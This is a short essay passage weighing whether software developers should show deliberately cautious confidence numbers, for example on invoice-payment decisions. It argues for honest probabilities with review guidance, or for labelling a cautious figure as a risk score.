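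Defenders of a cap can reply that many users see only the confidence number and have never worked out how high it should be before they act on it. Some will treat 99% as certainty. The developer may be the only person who knows both how the system fails and how much harm a mistake would do, so an accurate number could lead to worse decisions than a cautious one.

This objection is reasonable, but a cautious number is a poor way to tell users what to do. People respond weakly to small changes in stated confidence, and they may still take a 95% rating as permission to pay an invoice. The developer could display "99% likely to be correct: review before paying if a mistake would cost more than 100 times as much as a review". In a product with only one use and known costs, the system could show just "pay" or "review" and log the probability. If the software has room only for a number and the developer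 makes it deliberately cautious, the developer should label it a risk score so that nobody mistakes it for a probability.
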